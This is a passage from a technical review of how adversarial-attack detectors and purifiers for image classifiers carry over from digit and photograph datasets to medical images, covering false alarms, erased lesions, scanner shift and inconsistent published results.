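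A simplified example shows how the false alarms can arise. Suppose a detector measures the amount of fine detail, clean faces score between 1 and 2, and an attack adds 3. A threshold of 3 then separates clean faces from attacked ones perfectly. Photographs of fur, leaves and gravel contain more detail, so clean images in a varied collection might score from 1 to 6, and attacked ones from 4 to 9. The same threshold still catches every attack but also flags clean images that score above 3.

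In this example, raising the threshold to 6 would remove the false alarms but miss some attacks. The real detectors might also have done better on ImageNet with a new threshold, but the study reports no AUC that would show how much better. Its clearest result is that the settings did not transfer from faces to ImageNet.

The universal perturbation also made detection easier. Most attacks in earlier sections compute a different perturbation for each image, so the detector has to recognise a family of patterns. The near-perfect transfer from ImageNet to faces may not extend to those attacks.

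### Detectors designed for unfamiliar datasets

A single training set lacks variety, which is a reason to train on several. Li, Angelov and Suri trained a detector on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet in *Domain Generalization and Feature Fusion for Cross-domain Imperceptible Adversarial Attack Detection*. Their detector has two parts, one that extracts features and one that uses them to recognise attacks. They trained each part to work with versions of the other that were trained on different datasets, so that neither would rely on the peculiarities of a single dataset.

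The finished detector was tested without adaptation on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other depictions of ImageNet's objects. It correctly classified 75.0% of images as clean or attacked under FGSM, 76.3% under PGD and 72.5% under an attack that changes only fine detail. Guessing would give about 50% if half the images were attacked.

Seven other methods scored between 48% and 67%. These scores are weak evidence that detectors in general fail on new datasets, because some of the methods had other purposes. L-RED, for example, is meant to detect backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted during a classifier's training. The new method provides stronger evidence, because it was designed for unfamiliar images and still got about a quarter of them wrong, even though the attacks were the same as in training.

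In *DAMAD* (short for "database, attack, and model agnostic adversarial perturbation detector"), Agarwal, Goswami and colleagues (2022) also tried to make a detector independent of the dataset. The detector combines an autoencoder's compressed version of an image with texture statistics from a convolutional network. It is meant to capture traces that perturbations leave in any image, rather than learn how one classifier reacts to one attack.

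Agarwal and colleagues tested *DAMAD* on nearly 250,000 clean and attacked images from MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and three face databases. In some tests, the database, attack or network differed from the one used in training. They conclude that the method compares well with earlier detectors. None of the databases contains medical images, so the word "agnostic" in the method's name should not be taken to cover them.

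Judging such a claim also requires knowing which datasets were paired. In tests by Wang and colleagues, detectors were at least 95% accurate when moved between face datasets, but only 59% to 80% accurate when moved from those datasets to ImageNet. An average over many pairs could hide this difference, and digits differ from X-rays much more than one face dataset differs from another.

### Recognising new attacks on familiar images

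Researchers often use "generalise" to mean that a detector recognises attacks it did not see in training. Metzen and colleagues found that a detector trained on one attack also recognised similar and weaker ones. Vashagh and Razavi-Far point out that another method, AED-PADA, uses domain adaptation to recognise unseen attacks. The conflicting results of Ma and colleagues and of Watson and Al Moubayed on medical images also concern new attacks on a familiar dataset.

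Tests that use the same kind of clean images in training and testing provide little evidence of how a detector would perform on a new dataset, because they cannot show whether it would raise false alarms on unfamiliar kinds of clean images.

Wang and colleagues tested the same type of detector on new attacks and on new datasets. On MNIST, they trained it on one of six attacks and tested it on another, covering all 30 combinations. The false alarm rate stayed below 2%, but the detection rate fell as low as 77%. The detector was least reliable against Square and against FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier. When they changed the dataset, the detection rate stayed at 95% or above, and false alarms caused most of the errors. A detector that passes a test on new attacks can therefore still raise too many false alarms to be usable on new images.

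Changing the attack can also hurt a detector more than changing the dataset. Moitra and colleagues trained a detector on CIFAR-100 using only PGD attacks. It kept its score of 0.98 against PGD at 8/255 on every new dataset, but scored only 0.51 against FAB on CIFAR-100.

### From digits to clinical images

None of these experiments trained a detector on digits and then tested it on clinical images without retraining it. The closest evidence comes from detectors moved between photograph datasets, and it suggests that a detector trained on digits would transfer poorly.

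Digits vary even less than faces, and MNIST has no clean images with the fine grey texture found throughout X-rays and tissue slides. If training on uniform images causes false alarms on varied photographs, a detector trained on MNIST would probably flag many clean medical images. The problem might be less severe for chest X-rays than for ImageNet, because X-rays resemble one another much more than photographs of everyday objects do, but X-rays still differ from digits.

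The size of the perturbations could instead cause a detector to miss attacks. Attacks on digits need far larger budgets than attacks on medical images. In the tests by Moitra and colleagues, halving the budget was enough to defeat a detector moved to a new dataset. A detector trained on strong attacks against digits might therefore miss most of the much smaller perturbations in X-rays. Choosing a new threshold could reduce either false alarms or missed attacks, but would usually increase the other. A new threshold would not help if attacks moved the score in the opposite direction on medical images, as the Boundary attack did with Venkatesh and Steinbach's density measure.

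Varied photographs look like more promising training data than digits, since the detector trained on ImageNet made almost no errors on faces. That result doesn't show whether it would also work on X-rays, which, unlike the face images, aren't ordinary photographs.

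## Purifiers on digits and on clinical images

Purifiers alter the image, so they can remove details that a diagnosis depends on. Most use either an autoencoder, as MagNet does, or a diffusion model, which adds random noise to the image and then removes the noise.

### Rebuilding an image from a code

An autoencoder consists of an encoder f, which turns an image x into a list of numbers called the code, and a decoder g, which turns the code back into an image. Training adjusts both to minimise the average squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image:

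L = average of ‖x − g(f(x))‖²

A small code cannot store every pixel, so the network learns to store the patterns that most training images share. Suppose each training image contains only a vertical stroke. Two numbers, for the stroke's position and thickness, are enough to describe the image. If an attacker adds faint speckle, the code cannot store it, and the decoder draws a clean stroke.

MNIST suits this design because it has only ten kinds of shape on a background that is almost always black. The decoder can learn to leave the background empty, which removes any perturbation there. Photographs contain far more detail, and a small code cannot hold it all. In an example from *Towards Adversarial Purification using Denoising AutoEncoders* (Kalaria, Hazra and Chakrabarti, 2022), an attack made a classifier mistake an aeroplane for a truck. After the paper's autoencoder cleaned the image,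 the classifier labelled it a ship. The autoencoder had removed part of the aeroplane along with the perturbation.

Defense-GAN, which Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa proposed in 2018, instead uses a generator G, a network that turns a short list of numbers z into an image of a digit. For each incoming image x, Defense-GAN searches for the z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖² and passes G(z) to the classifier. Because the generator has learned to produce only digits, its output should not contain the perturbation. The search is slow. One later test used 200 steps from each of ten starting points, or 2,000 steps per digit.

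### Results on digits and small photographs

Kalaria and colleagues compared their autoencoder with MagNet and Defense-GAN on MNIST, at a perturbation budget of 0.1. The attacks were not designed to get past the purifiers. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in per cent.

| Purifier | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4 | 26.9 | 12.9 | 0 |
| MagNet (2017) | 95.0 | 69.0 | 49.0 | 45.0 |
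| Defense-GAN (2018) | 96.9 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 93.6 |
| Denoising autoencoder (2022) | 97.3 | 93.4 | 91.2 | 90.7 |

The figures for MagNet and Defense-GAN come from a rival team. These accuracies may not reflect MagNet's ability to flag an image instead of cleaning it.

Li, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders*, tested their purifier on MNIST digits with a perturbation budget of 0.3 and on CIFAR-10 photographs with a budget of 8/255. The Carlini-Wagner attack had no fixed budget. The attacks were also not designed to account for the purifier.

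| Images | MNIST, no purifier | MNIST, purified | CIFAR-10, no purifier | CIFAR-10, purified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.6 | 99.1 | 89.2 | 63.5 |
| FGSM | 41.1 | 96.5 | 22.6 | 63.1 |
| PGD | 1.6 | 97.1 | 10.4 | 62.8 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.0 | 96.6 | 0.0 | 62.7 |

On photographs, the purifier removed almost all the effect of the attacks, since accuracy was nearly the same on clean and attacked images. But it also lowered the classifier's accuracy on clean images by 26 points, compared with half a point on digits, so the MNIST results alone would not have shown its main weakness.

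The loss on photographs occurred despite steps Li and colleagues took to prevent it. They trained the purifier on attacked images to produce output that the classifier would label correctly. On CIFAR-10, they added a penalty for changing clean images, which they had found unnecessary on MNIST. They also switched to a U-Net, an autoencoder with extra connections that carry fine detail past the code, because a narrow code blurs complex images.

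Kalaria and colleagues had a similar problem with their autoencoder, which lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.4% to 79.0% and still left accuracy under BIM at only 36.7%. They did better by keeping the original image and adjusting it in small steps to reduce its reconstruction error. Increasing the steps from 12 to 18 raised accuracy under BIM from 63.2% to 70.2% but lowered clean accuracy from 87.9% to 84.3%. Their best versions reached about 91% on clean images and 70% to 73% under BIM, partly because they stopped adjusting an image once its reconstruction error was typical of clean images.

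### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from images. During training, the researcher mixes a clean image x with noise n:

xₜ = √aₜ · x + √(1 − aₜ) · n

The number aₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the step t increases, so the image gradually turns into pure noise. The network receives xₜ and learns to predict n. To purify an image, the system adds a moderate amount of noise, then runs the network repeatedly and removes a little of the predicted noise each time.

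The perturbation disappears because the added noise is much larger. *MedFedPure* (Karami, Nemati and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model with 1,000 steps to purify brain scans. With the paper's settings, aₜ is about 0.90 at step 100, so each pixel is scaled to 95% of its original value and the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. That is about 21 times the largest change the paper's attack could make to a pixel.

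A purifier must add enough noise to disrupt the adversarial perturbation without destroying the content of the image, as Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Divide and Conquer*. They therefore add strong noise only where the classifier's attention is greatest, and weak noise elsewhere. They tested this on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and SVHN. It could be risky on medical images, because a good classifier's attention should be greatest at the lesion, so in a clean scan the lesion would receive the strongest noise.

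Diffusion purifiers can also reduce accuracy on clean images that differ from the training data. Chen and Lu (2025), in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, attribute this to a difference in how classifiers and diffusion models are trained. Classifiers usually learn from images with altered colours or orientations, so they can recognise somewhat unusual inputs, but diffusion models usually learn from unaltered images and make unusual inputs look more like those. Clean accuracy on a standard test set can hide this problem, because the test images closely resemble the training images. The problem could arise when a hospital buys a new scanner or sees a patient with a rare disease.

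Chen and Lu also measured how much purifiers change clean ImageNet photographs. DiffPure, an early diffusion purifier on which several others build, had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 25.5 decibels. This corresponds to a typical change of about 14 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel, which is larger than the change many attacks make. Chen and Lu's own purifier, a masked autoencoder trained to turn attacked images back into clean ones, had a ratio of 34.8 decibels, or a change of about five levels.

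Diffusion is also slow, because the model runs its network at every step, while an autoencoder processes the image once. Chen and Lu note that purifiers typically go 10% to 15% of the way to pure noise, which means 100 to 150 runs per image if the full process has 1,000 steps and the purifier skips none. Pei and colleagues report that replacing a repeated part of their own procedure with a single extra run at each step cut time and memory by 90%. Karami and colleagues still list speed as a problem to solve before hospitals can use their system in real time.

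### How a small lesion can disappear

Training penalizes an autoencoder very little for erasing a small lesion. If a lung nodule covers 8 by 8 pixels of a 224 by 224 X-ray and is 0.2 brighter than the tissue around it, replacing it with normal tissue raises the average squared error by only about 0.00005. Erasing a 3 by 3 piece of white stroke from an MNIST digit raises the error by about 0.011, more than 200 times as much. An autoencoder therefore learns to reproduce strokes accurately long before it learns to preserve nodules.

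A diffusion purifier is more likely to preserve a large lesion than a small one because noise averages out over many pixels. With noise of 0.32 per pixel, the average over the 64 pixels of the nodule varies by only about 0.04, so the nodule still stands out. For a lesion of 2 by 2 pixels, the average varies by 0.16, almost as much as the lesion's own contrast. The network then has to fill in the area from what it learned in training, and if most of its training scans show healthy tissue there, it will probably draw healthy tissue. A white digit stroke differs from its black background by about 1, so it is visible through the noise even in a single pixel.

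The model can also make the opposite error and add a lesion to a healthy scan. Either error affects classification accuracy only if it changes the classifier's answer. Accuracy also may not reflect damage to findings outside the classifier's task, such as a nodule on an X-ray taken to check for pneumonia.

### An autoencoder for pneumonia X-rays

*Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning* (Ashraf, Siddiqi and Farooq, 2024) tested an autoencoder on chest X-rays of children aged one to five. Three classifiers labeled the X-rays as normal, bacterial pneumonia or viral pneumonia. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy in per cent, with the lowest and highest results over five perturbation budgets from 0.001 to 0.4.

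| Classifier | Clean, no autoencoder | FGSM | FGSM, purified | PGD | PGD, purified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 84 | 34–38 | 42–45 | 31–38 | 43–49 |
| VGG16 | 86 | 31–35 | 41–46 | 30–37 | 44–46 |
| Combined network | 82.6 | 28–37 | 31–40 | 30–36 | 38–46 |

Guessing would be right about 33% of the time, so even the best purified result, 49%, is of little clinical use. In one case, the autoencoder lowered accuracy under FGSM from 37% to 33%. Ashraf and colleagues do not report accuracy on clean X-rays processed by the autoencoder, so any harm to patients whose X-rays have not been attacked is unknown.

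The network is very similar to the one Li and colleagues used on digits. Both have two convolutional layers with 32 filters, halve the image's width and height after each layer, and use a matching decoder. On digits, this design raised accuracy under PGD from 1.6% to 97.1%. However, the two teams trained their networks differently, so the difference in results may not be due to the X-rays.

Li and colleagues trained their purifier on attacked digits, whereas Ashraf and colleagues trained theirs to copy 3,000 clean X-rays. A network trained to copy images learns to remove perturbations only if its code, the internal representation from which it rebuilds the image, is too small to hold them. According to the published list of layers, the code for an X-ray has 100,352 numbers, twice the number of pixels in the image. The digit network's code is also twice the size of its image, but that network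 learned what to remove by training on attacked digits.

The X-ray network also copied its input imprecisely. Its average squared error on validation images was 0.0173, which means a typical error of 0.13 per pixel if pixel values run from 0 to 1. That is over 100 times the smallest perturbation budget in the study. Erasing the nodule in the earlier example would have raised this error by only 0.3%.

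The published figures are also inconsistent. Ashraf and colleagues say that PGD reduced accuracy by up to 67%, but their results for that case show a fall of 53 points, from 86% to 33%. More seriously, they report recall on clean X-rays, weighted by class size, as 0.33 to 0.38. Recall weighted this way equals accuracy by definition, yet they report clean accuracies of 82.6% to 86%. If the recall figures are right, the classifiers were close to guessing before any attack, which would explain why accuracy under attack was about the same at a budget of 0.001 as at 0.4.

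Their review of earlier work describes another mixed result. In 2022, Kansal and colleagues tested HGD, a denoising network first developed for photographs, on X-rays of COVID-19 patients. It improved accuracy by up to 74 points in white-box tests. In black-box tests, where the attacker lacked access to the classifier, it never improved accuracy and sometimes lowered it, by as much as 31 points.

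### JPEG compression in Medical Aegis

*Medical Aegis* (Yao, He and Zhou, 2021) uses a much simpler purifier. It saves the image as a JPEG, which discards fine detail that people hardly notice. It then runs a trained detector on features from four depths of the classifier, because attacks change the early layers less easily than the late ones.

They tested it on 3,663 retinal photographs and 5,863 chest X-rays, using attacks with budgets of up to 16/256. With a ResNet-50 classifier and attacks that ignored the defence, the detector alone had an AUC of 0.977 to 0.993 on retinal images and 0.895 to 0.983 on X-rays. Adding compression raised the AUC to 1.000 on X-rays for every attack. On retinal images, it raised the AUC to at least 0.998 for all attacks except one version of Carlini-Wagner, where it fell from 0.977 to 0.923.

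Yao, He and Zhou suspect that the detector overfitted to the attacks it was trained on. Another possible reason is that compression removed part of a very small perturbation, leaving less to detect. If the classifier's answer was then correct again, missing the attack would do no harm but would still lower the AUC.

Compression had little effect on diagnosis. The AUC of a VGG-16 network fell from 0.997 to 0.996 at the chosen JPEG quality, and to 0.991 at a lower quality. Reducing the images to 16 brightness levels instead lowered the AUC to 0.968, whereas digits stay intact with only two levels. An overall AUC can also hide losses in particular patients. For the retinal images, Yao, He and Zhou combined all grades of disease into one class, so damage to the faint signs of mild disease could be hard to see in the average.

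Purifiers that looked strong against attackers who didn't know about them have often failed against attackers who did. Medical Aegis reportedly withstood attackers who knew about it, but its own team ran those attacks, so the result needs independent confirmation.

### MedFedPure and its fixed share of suspicious scans

MedFedPure, from November 2025, combines a detector with a diffusion purifier. Karami and colleagues designed it for federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared classifier without exchanging patients' scans. They used 3,000 brain MRI scans, resized to 224 by 224 pixels, each showing either a tumour or a healthy brain.

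The detector is a masked autoencoder. During training, it divides each clean scan into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, hides three quarters of them and learns to reconstruct the hidden ones. It scores new scans by their reconstruction error. The system sends the highest-scoring 18% to the purifier, which uses more steps for higher scores. The remaining scans go straight to the classifier.

The table compares MedFedPure with pFedDef, a federated system that uses adversarial training but no purifier. The attack was PGD with a budget of 0.015, or about 4/255, and the figures are accuracies in per cent.

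| Dataset | System | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | pFedDef | 68.64 | 14.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | MedFedPure | 88.11 | 77.98 |
| Brain MRI | pFedDef | 98.33 | 49.50 |
| Brain MRI | MedFedPure | 97.67 | 87.33 |

Purifying a fixed share of scans causes problems because the number of attacks varies. In a batch of 100 clean scans, the system purifies 18. If 10 scans are attacked and the detector ranks them all at the top, the system purifies those 10 and 8 clean ones. If 50 are attacked, at least 32 reach the classifier unpurified, however well the detector ranks them. A hospital that processes 1,000 scans a day would alter 180 of them even if it were never attacked. Staff might review a scan after a detector raises an alarm, but nobody has to review the purified scans, so nobody may notice if the purifier has changed how a tumour looks.

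The rule also makes the main result hard to explain. If every test scan was attacked and the system purified only 18% of them, purification could have corrected at most 18% of the answers. Yet accuracy was 38 points higher than with pFedDef. Differences in how the two systems trained their classifiers may account for the rest. Karami and colleagues also describe using a fixed threshold instead of the ranking. If they set it so that 18% of clean scans exceeded it, far more than 18% of the attacked scans could have exceeded it and been purified. They do not report results for their own classifier without the purifier, which would show how much purification contributed.

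The small drop in clean accuracy, from 98.33% to 97.67%, is encouraging. The percentages would fit a test set of 600 scans, where the difference would be only four scans. But accuracy does not show whether the additional errors were missed tumours or false alarms, and the study did not compare tumours before and after purification. The pneumonia X-ray and Medical Aegis studies did not compare lesions before and after purification either. Karami and colleagues leave attackers who know about the defence to future work.

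### Which kinds of transfer the purifier results support

The evidence for method transfer is weak. Karami and colleagues found that MedFedPure worked on both photographs and brain scans after refitting, but they did not test it on digits. Autoencoders have been effective on digits, but the 2024 X-ray study is too unreliable to show whether they work on clinical images. Li and colleagues point out that Defense-GAN's inventors did not claim it worked even on CIFAR-10.

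None of these studies compares the same set of purifiers on digits and clinical images. The only evidence on whether defences keep their ranking from digits to other images comes from photographs, and it points against this. When Kalaria and colleagues used their autoencoder's output directly, it beat adversarial training on attacked digits, with 91% accuracy compared with 35% under PGD. On CIFAR-10 photographs, it did worse than adversarial training, with 37% accuracy compared with 48% under BIM.

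Researchers also changed the settings for each dataset, so they did not test whether the same settings work across datasets. Karami and colleagues purified 5% of CIFAR-10 images but 18% of brain scans. Li and colleagues left out a penalty when working with digits but needed it for photographs.

Some evidence supports reusing a trained purifier within a single type of image. Chen and Lu report that their purifier, trained on CIFAR-10, outperformed diffusion purifiers trained on ImageNet when tested on ImageNet. When Li and colleagues moved a purifier between digit classifiers, accuracy on clean digits stayed above 96% with three other convolutional networks but fell to 79.7% with a network that had no convolutional layers. Training the purifier with three classifiers at once raised accuracy with that network to 95.0%. None of these tests used a purifier trained on digits to clean medical images.

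## How digits differ from clinical images, and why the causes are hard to separate

If a detector works on digits but fails on chest X-rays, the cause might be the X-rays' size, their texture, their labels or the network that classifies them. Each can change a detector's scores even if the detector stays the same. Most studies change all of them at once, so their results rarely show why a method worked or failed on a dataset.

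### Image size and the perturbation budget

A larger image gives an attacker more pixels to change, but also gives a detector more places to find the change. Which effect is stronger depends partly on how one measures the perturbation.

Take an attack on a digit with a budget of 0.3, one of the budgets Venkatesh and Steinbach used, and an attack on a 224 by 224 colour image with a budget of 1/255, at which most of the attacks by Ma and colleagues succeeded. The digit attack can change each pixel 76.5 times as much, since 0.3 × 255 = 76.5. The Euclidean length of the perturbation (the square root of the summed squared changes) gives a much smaller gap. If all n numbers in an image change by the full budget ε, the length is

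ε × √n

The digit's perturbation has a length of 0.3 × 28 = 8.4. The colour image has 150,528 numbers, so its perturbation has a length of 388/255, or about 1.5. The digit's perturbation is only about 5.5 times as long.

A detector that responds to odd values in single pixels depends on the first ratio. If it detects only changes of at least 0.05 in some pixel, it could catch the digit attack but never the clinical one. Kernel density and LID measure distances between features, and tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a feature, so the clinical attack may not be weaker for these detectors.

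Even the published budget can be ambiguous. Many networks take pixel values from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as the usual 0 to 1, so a budget of 0.02 on the wider scale equals 0.01 on the usual one. Ma and colleagues rescale their images to the wider range but do not make clear which scale their budget uses. If it uses the wider one, their attack changes a pixel by at most half a brightness level, and the digit attack's budget is 153 times as large.

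Two studies of photographs tested detection at several image sizes. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) used the same detector on faces and ImageNet objects at 32, 64 and 128 pixels a side. Detection of FGSM, BIM and PGD improved as the images grew, but DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner remained as hard to detect. This may be because the first three attacks use a fixed limit on the change to each pixel, so doubling the sides of an image doubles the possible L2 length of the perturbation. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner look for the smallest change that works, so they need not make a larger change to a larger image.

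*Adversarial Examples are Misaligned in Diffusion Model Manifolds* (2024) reports a detection AUC against PGD at 1/255 of 0.991 for ImageNet photographs at 224 pixels and 0.998 at 512 pixels. Over the same increase in size, the false alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 2.6%, and the perturbation's maximum L2 norm rose from 1.5 to 3.5. So the larger size of clinical images does not seem to make detection harder in itself, and it may help against attacks with a fixed per-pixel budget.

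### Background, texture and the number of classes

MNIST digits have a blank border, where a detector can treat any change as suspicious. Some medical images have blank regions too. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues used brain scans from which software had removed the skull, leaving an empty background. A detector that relies on an empty background might work on these scans but fail on tissue images, where cells fill the frame. It might also mistake compressed images for attacks, because compression can leave faint traces around edges.

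Fine texture can hide a perturbation. For example, a detector that scores images by reconstruction error will give even a clean tissue image a high score if it cannot reproduce the grain. Texture can also affect the classifier. Ma and colleagues used saliency maps, which show where changing a pixel most affects the output, and found much larger sensitive areas in some medical images than in photographs. They attribute this to rich biological textures, although they concede that photographs can have complex textures too. The stress test by Yao and colleagues suggested that such sensitivity may also make attacks easier to detect.

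An attack on a classifier with k classes can cause k(k − 1) kinds of error, because each class can be mistaken for any of the others. There are 90 for the ten digits but only two for X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" or "no finding", so a detector trained on attacked X-rays has fewer patterns to learn.

Ma and colleagues varied the number of classes within one X-ray collection. Under FGSM with a budget of 0.3/255, accuracy was 16.3% with two classes, 10.1% with three and 3.0% with four. They concluded that more classes make a classifier more vulnerable. However, accuracy on clean X-rays also fell, from 94.0% with two classes to 90.0% with three and 84.3% with four, so the classifiers with more classes were less accurate even without an attack. They ran their detectors only on the two-class version, so the experiment does not show how the number of classes affects detection.

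### Pretraining, clean accuracy and label noise

Researchers usually train a small digit classifier from scratch, but they often build a clinical classifier from a large network pretrained on ImageNet. This changes the features that most detectors measure. Ma and colleagues argue that such networks are too large for simple medical tasks, so the classifier's error rises steeply around each image and a tiny perturbation can fool it. They compared medical images with photographs to support this, but training a small network on the same X-rays would test it more directly.

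Low clean accuracy may cause false alarms, as with feature squeezing, and it also changes which images are tested. Ma and colleagues tested detectors only on images that the classifier got right. This excluded about 9% of their retinal photographs and 12% of their skin images, but would exclude fewer than 1% of digits with a good digit classifier. A hospital's detector would also have to score the misclassified images, which may cause more false alarms than the rest because they are unusual or close to another class.

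Label noise is the share of images with a wrong label. People rarely disagree about a digit, but two radiologists can read the same X-ray differently. Suppose 5% of the training X-rays labelled "normal" actually show pneumonia, and an attack makes the classifier call another pneumonia X-ray normal. A kernel density detector compares this X-ray with the training images labelled "normal". Because some of those also show pneumonia, the attacked X-ray has close neighbours and looks less suspicious than it should. Wrong labels also distort the test. If the classifier correctly finds pneumonia in an X-ray labelled "normal", the researchers count an error and exclude the image from the test.

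### New scanners and hospitals

All MNIST digits went through the same preparation, whereas clinical images change as hospitals buy new scanners, change their settings and treat different patients. Many detectors flag images that differ from clean training images, so they may flag an image from a new scanner even though nobody has attacked it.

The clearest measurements come from research on out-of-distribution detection, which aims to flag any input unlike the training data, whatever the cause. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) tested 24 such methods on medical images. In one test, the classifier had to recognise dividing cells in small crops from microscope slides of tumours. The Mahalanobis detector achieved an AUC of 0.992 at separating the familiar images from images taken mainly with different scanners. A version that used only the classifier's second-to-last layer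 scored 0.586. Gutbrod and colleagues explain that early layers respond to basic features such as edges and colours, where a change of scanner is more likely to show.

The better version did much worse when the scanner and hospital stayed the same and only the type of cell changed. Gutbrod and colleagues therefore warn that its high scores may be misleading. They also chose each layer's weight using examples of unfamiliar images, not attacks, so 0.992 does not predict how many false alarms an attack detector would raise. It does show that the features such a detector uses can strongly reflect which scanner was used.

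In *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers (2025) measured false alarms directly. They trained six methods on MRI scans of healthy brains to find lesions, and several of these methods use reconstruction error, as MagNet does. After fixing each threshold on separate scans, they tested the methods on three groups of healthy people. The share of healthy tissue flagged differed widely between the groups. It was generally highest on scans from weaker 1.5-tesla machines, which were rare in the training data, and lowest on a set that resembled the training scans.

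The groups also contained different people, and in another dataset the methods flagged more healthy tissue in older people and in men. Frotscher and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the scans or the patients caused the differences. To isolate the scanner's effect, they compared stroke patients with similar amounts of damaged tissue on familiar and unfamiliar scanners. Most reconstruction-based methods found large lesions less accurately on unfamiliar scanners, while methods that compare network features were mostly unaffected.

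In *CURE-OOD*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) came closer to changing one factor at a time. They used CT scans of 2,366 patients with head and neck cancer and trained networks to predict survival. For each test they split the scans by a single setting, for instance training on slices 2 mm thick and testing on slices 2.5 mm thick. The table gives two detectors' AUC for recognising scans with the unfamiliar setting. One detector computes an "energy" from the network's raw outputs, and the other uses dropout.

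| Setting that changed | Energy | Dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel spacing | 0.394 | 0.535 |
| Exposure time | 0.381 | 0.404 |
| Slice thickness | 0.459 | 0.478 |
| Tube current | 0.420 | 0.471 |

With 100 scans in each group, chance can easily move an AUC by 0.08, so the results for slice thickness are compatible with guessing, but those for exposure time are not. For exposure time, both detectors tended to give the familiar scans more suspicious scores. A change of setting can therefore lower a detector's score as well as raise it, and a lower score would cause no false alarms but might hide an attack. Part of the failure probably comes from the task, since Zhao and colleagues point out that these methods were designed for classifiers, not for predicting survival. The design is also not perfectly controlled, because the hospital collected the scans over 12 years and several settings may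 have changed together.

Adversarial detectors sometimes flag images with harmless changes. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) added random noise to images and kept only those whose predicted class did not change. With a threshold set for 5% false alarms, the detector flagged 4.8% of these images at a noise level of 4/255 but 17.5% at 32/255. With a stricter threshold set for 1%, it flagged 12.4% at 32/255. In *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (2019), detectors flagged almost all digits that had been distorted in ways that do not seem to trouble human readers.

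Whether such an alarm is false depends on the detector's purpose. The distorted digits often misled the classifiers, so flagging them was useful. *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions* (2020) therefore proposes the same score for finding attacks and for monitoring harmful changes in the data. But if a score also rises when image quality drops, a hospital cannot use it to tell whether someone has tampered with a scan.

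Two studies from 2026 report better results on photographs. Zhou and colleagues tested their batch detector on CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of photographs in the style of CIFAR-10. The detector flagged fewer than 10% of the clean batches and caught every batch attacked with PGD at 4/255. They suggest resetting the threshold to allow for known harmless changes, which a hospital could do with clean scans from a new machine. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports 96.4% accuracy for its detector under one common kind of random noise. A new scanner can change contrast, sharpness and resolution as well as noise, so these results do not establish how well either detector would work in a hospital.

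### Differences between the attacks

The attacks differ between studies as much as the images do. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues, 2020) examined attackers who cannot access a hospital's classifier and prepare their attacks on a substitute network. The study varied whether the two networks were pretrained on ImageNet, whether they were trained on the same medical images and whether they shared an architecture. The table shows the diagnostic AUC of the hospital's classifier, averaged over FGSM and PGD attacks and two architectures. A lower AUC means a more successful attack. The perturbation budget was 0.02, with pixel values scaled from −1 to 1.

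| Hospital's network and substitute | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Pretrained, same images and design | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| From scratch, no attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| From scratch, same images and design | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| From scratch, different images | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| From scratch, different design | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
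| From scratch, different images and design | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

Pretraining both networks made the attacks much more successful on retinal photographs and X-rays but less successful on tissue. Bortsova and colleagues noticed that pretraining had also improved diagnosis on the first two but not on tissue. They suggest that networks that benefit from pretraining keep more of what they learned from ImageNet and so resemble each other more.

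They did not test any detectors, but their results matter for studies that did, because many of those studies count only successful attacks. If one team pretrains its networks and another does not, the second may have far fewer successful attacks, mostly on images that were easy to misclassify. The two teams would then test their detectors on different kinds of image, even if both started from the same X-rays.

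The same budget can also produce a more visible attack in some images than in others. At 0.02, Bortsova and colleagues could faintly see the perturbation in X-rays but could hardly see it in retinal and tissue images. They also found that perturbations became visible before the attacks reached full strength. They therefore question Ma and colleagues' conclusion, drawn from attacks with full access to the classifier, that medical classifiers are easier to attack than others.

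### Why existing comparisons cannot identify a cause

The table sets the three datasets in Venkatesh and Steinbach's experiment beside the chest X-rays that Ma and colleagues used.

| | MNIST | PathMNIST | OrganMNIST | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers per image | 784 | 2,352 | 784 | 150,528 |
| Content | Digits, grey | Tissue, colour | CT slices, grey | X-rays, grey |
| Classes | 10 | 9 | 11 | 2 |
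| Classifier | 5 layers | 8 layers | 8 layers | 50 layers, pretrained |
| Clean accuracy | 99.2% | 96% | 99.1% | 94.0% |

Every row of the table differs between MNIST and the chest X-rays, so any of these properties, alone or together, could cause a difference in detection. Comparing PathMNIST with OrganMNIST narrows the possible causes, because their images have the same width and height and their networks differ only in the input layer. Under strong FGSM, density fell well below its clean value on OrganMNIST's CT slices but not on PathMNIST's tissue images. Image size and network depth cannot explain this, which leaves colour, texture, the number of classes and clean accuracy.

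Testing 100,000 X-rays from one collection instead of 1,000 gives a more precise AUC for that collection and classifier, but it does not show how much the AUC would change with another hospital's X-rays. Each collection, however many images it contains, is only one observation for testing whether results on digits predict results on clinical datasets.

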